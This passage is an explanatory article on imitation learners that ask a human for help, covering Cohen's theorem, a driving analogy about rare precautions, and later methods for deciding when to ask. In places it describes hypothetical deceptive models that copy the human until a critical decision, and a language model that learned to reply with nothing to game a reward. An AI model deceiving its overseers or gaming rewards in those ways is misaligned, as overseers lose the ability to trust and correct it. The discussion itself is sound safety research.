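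This protection is much weaker for precautions that work over many trips, because the per-trip factors multiply. Suppose the driver tests the brakes on 5 percent of trips, and the car has one model that includes these tests and one that doesn't. The car asks the driver on 5 percent of trips, so a test happens on only 0.25 percent of trips. The chance of making 100 trips without a test is 0.6 percent for the driver and 78 percent for the car. The car is only 1.05 times as likely as the driver to skip the test on a given trip, but over 100 trips that factor grows to about 131.

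The theorem also assumes that the demonstrator acts on the same history the imitator has, so it doesn't cover the driver who brakes for pedestrians who don't appear in the recordings.

Cohen and colleagues point out that some events may happen when the demonstrator acts but never when the imitator does. Their theorem bounds the reverse KL divergence, which can stay small even if the imitator omits a rare behavior. They also prove that the imitator's own action probabilities approach the demonstrator's. At any step, the total amount by which they fall short is at most the probability of asking. So if a driver pauses on 1 percent of approaches, the probability of asking must fall below 1 percent before this result guarantees that the car ever pauses on its own.

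### What asking costs

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agent who chooses four restaurant features for each of three demanding clients. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent, including the correct one. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times, or for roughly 4 percent of the recommendations, and no client quit. In the run they illustrate, the requests were concentrated near the start.

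This problem was small enough to compute. Cohen and colleagues concede that realistic models will seldom include the exact demonstrator, and that they have no general advice on choosing α. A small α makes the imitator less likely to discard the true model, but it also leads to more requests.

Commenting on Michael Cohen's AI Alignment Forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Paul Christiano described a case with many wrong models, each of which predicts the human correctly until a different critical decision. The imitator might then need a separate request for help to expose each one. Cohen replied that such a model has to work out both the right answer and when to depart from it, so it should be more complex than an honest model and start with less weight. Christiano was not convinced, and also questioned whether it is always safe to wait for help. In the theorem,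 the demonstrator takes over within the same step, but a driver who has been reading may need several seconds to take over.

One approximation is to train several neural networks and ask for help when they disagree. Evan Hubinger objected in the same discussion that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike. If every network has lost the pausing behavior, they all output "go" and the car never asks for help.

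Cohen, Bengio and colleagues share this concern in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). They regard such an ensemble as a possible step forward. Where a catastrophe is possible, however, they are reluctant to recommend it without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant modes of the posterior (the weighted range of models still under consideration). They know of no practical way to approximate the full method, and they call the continuing need for human oversight a possible drawback.

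Their paper proposes that the reverse KL penalty in language model training should measure distance from the asking imitator instead of an ordinary imitator of human text. In an experiment that used an ordinary imitator as the reference, a language model played a teacher and received rewards for cheerful replies from a simulated student. Its total divergence from the reference could not exceed 20 nats, but it still learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student earned half the maximum reward. A model within a given reverse KL of the asking imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator, so the proposed method would rule out behavior that the demonstrator never shows. But it would do little to preserve rare questions, because reverse KL barely penalizes dropping them.

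### Newer methods for deciding when to ask

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) replace the collection of models with a measure of similarity between states. Their agent asks a mentor for help when a state is unlike those it knows. They prove that both the number of requests and the total reward lost relative to the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, even if some mistakes are irreversible. A missing precaution counts against the agent if it lowers the reward. But in an n-dimensional state space, the bound on lost reward grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is nearly linear in T when n is ten. The policies they consider also take one fixed action in each state, which suits a pause at every hedge better than an occasional pause at an open junction.

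*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies a related rule to several existing models. The program draws an output from one of them and accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely the output is under the models that assign it the lowest probabilities. If it accepts nothing within R attempts, it abstains. With the two driver models, one attempt and the strictest setting, it goes 90 percent of the time and abstains 10 percent, like the asking imitator. With two attempts, it goes 99 percent of the time and abstains 1 percent. Extra attempts thus replace most of the abstentions with going and restore no pauses. Kalai and colleagues also warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little in their long answers, so the program would often abstain.

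Practical robot systems use simpler signals. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) reports that fixed uncertainty thresholds adapt poorly as a policy improves. Its driving agent instead learns to predict when a human supervisor would step in. *ARMADA* (2025) detects failures in robots doing tasks such as folding towels and calls for a human. It needed more help than a comparison system in the first round, but its human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of further training, compared with 8.8 for the other system. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a learned policy for alerting people during exploration had a 63 percent success rate per alert, versus 47 percent in the comparison condition.

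These results are about using human attention efficiently, not about whether rare precautions survive. A system that asks for help when it detects signs of failure may ask too late at the hedge, because nothing looks wrong until the crossing car appears.
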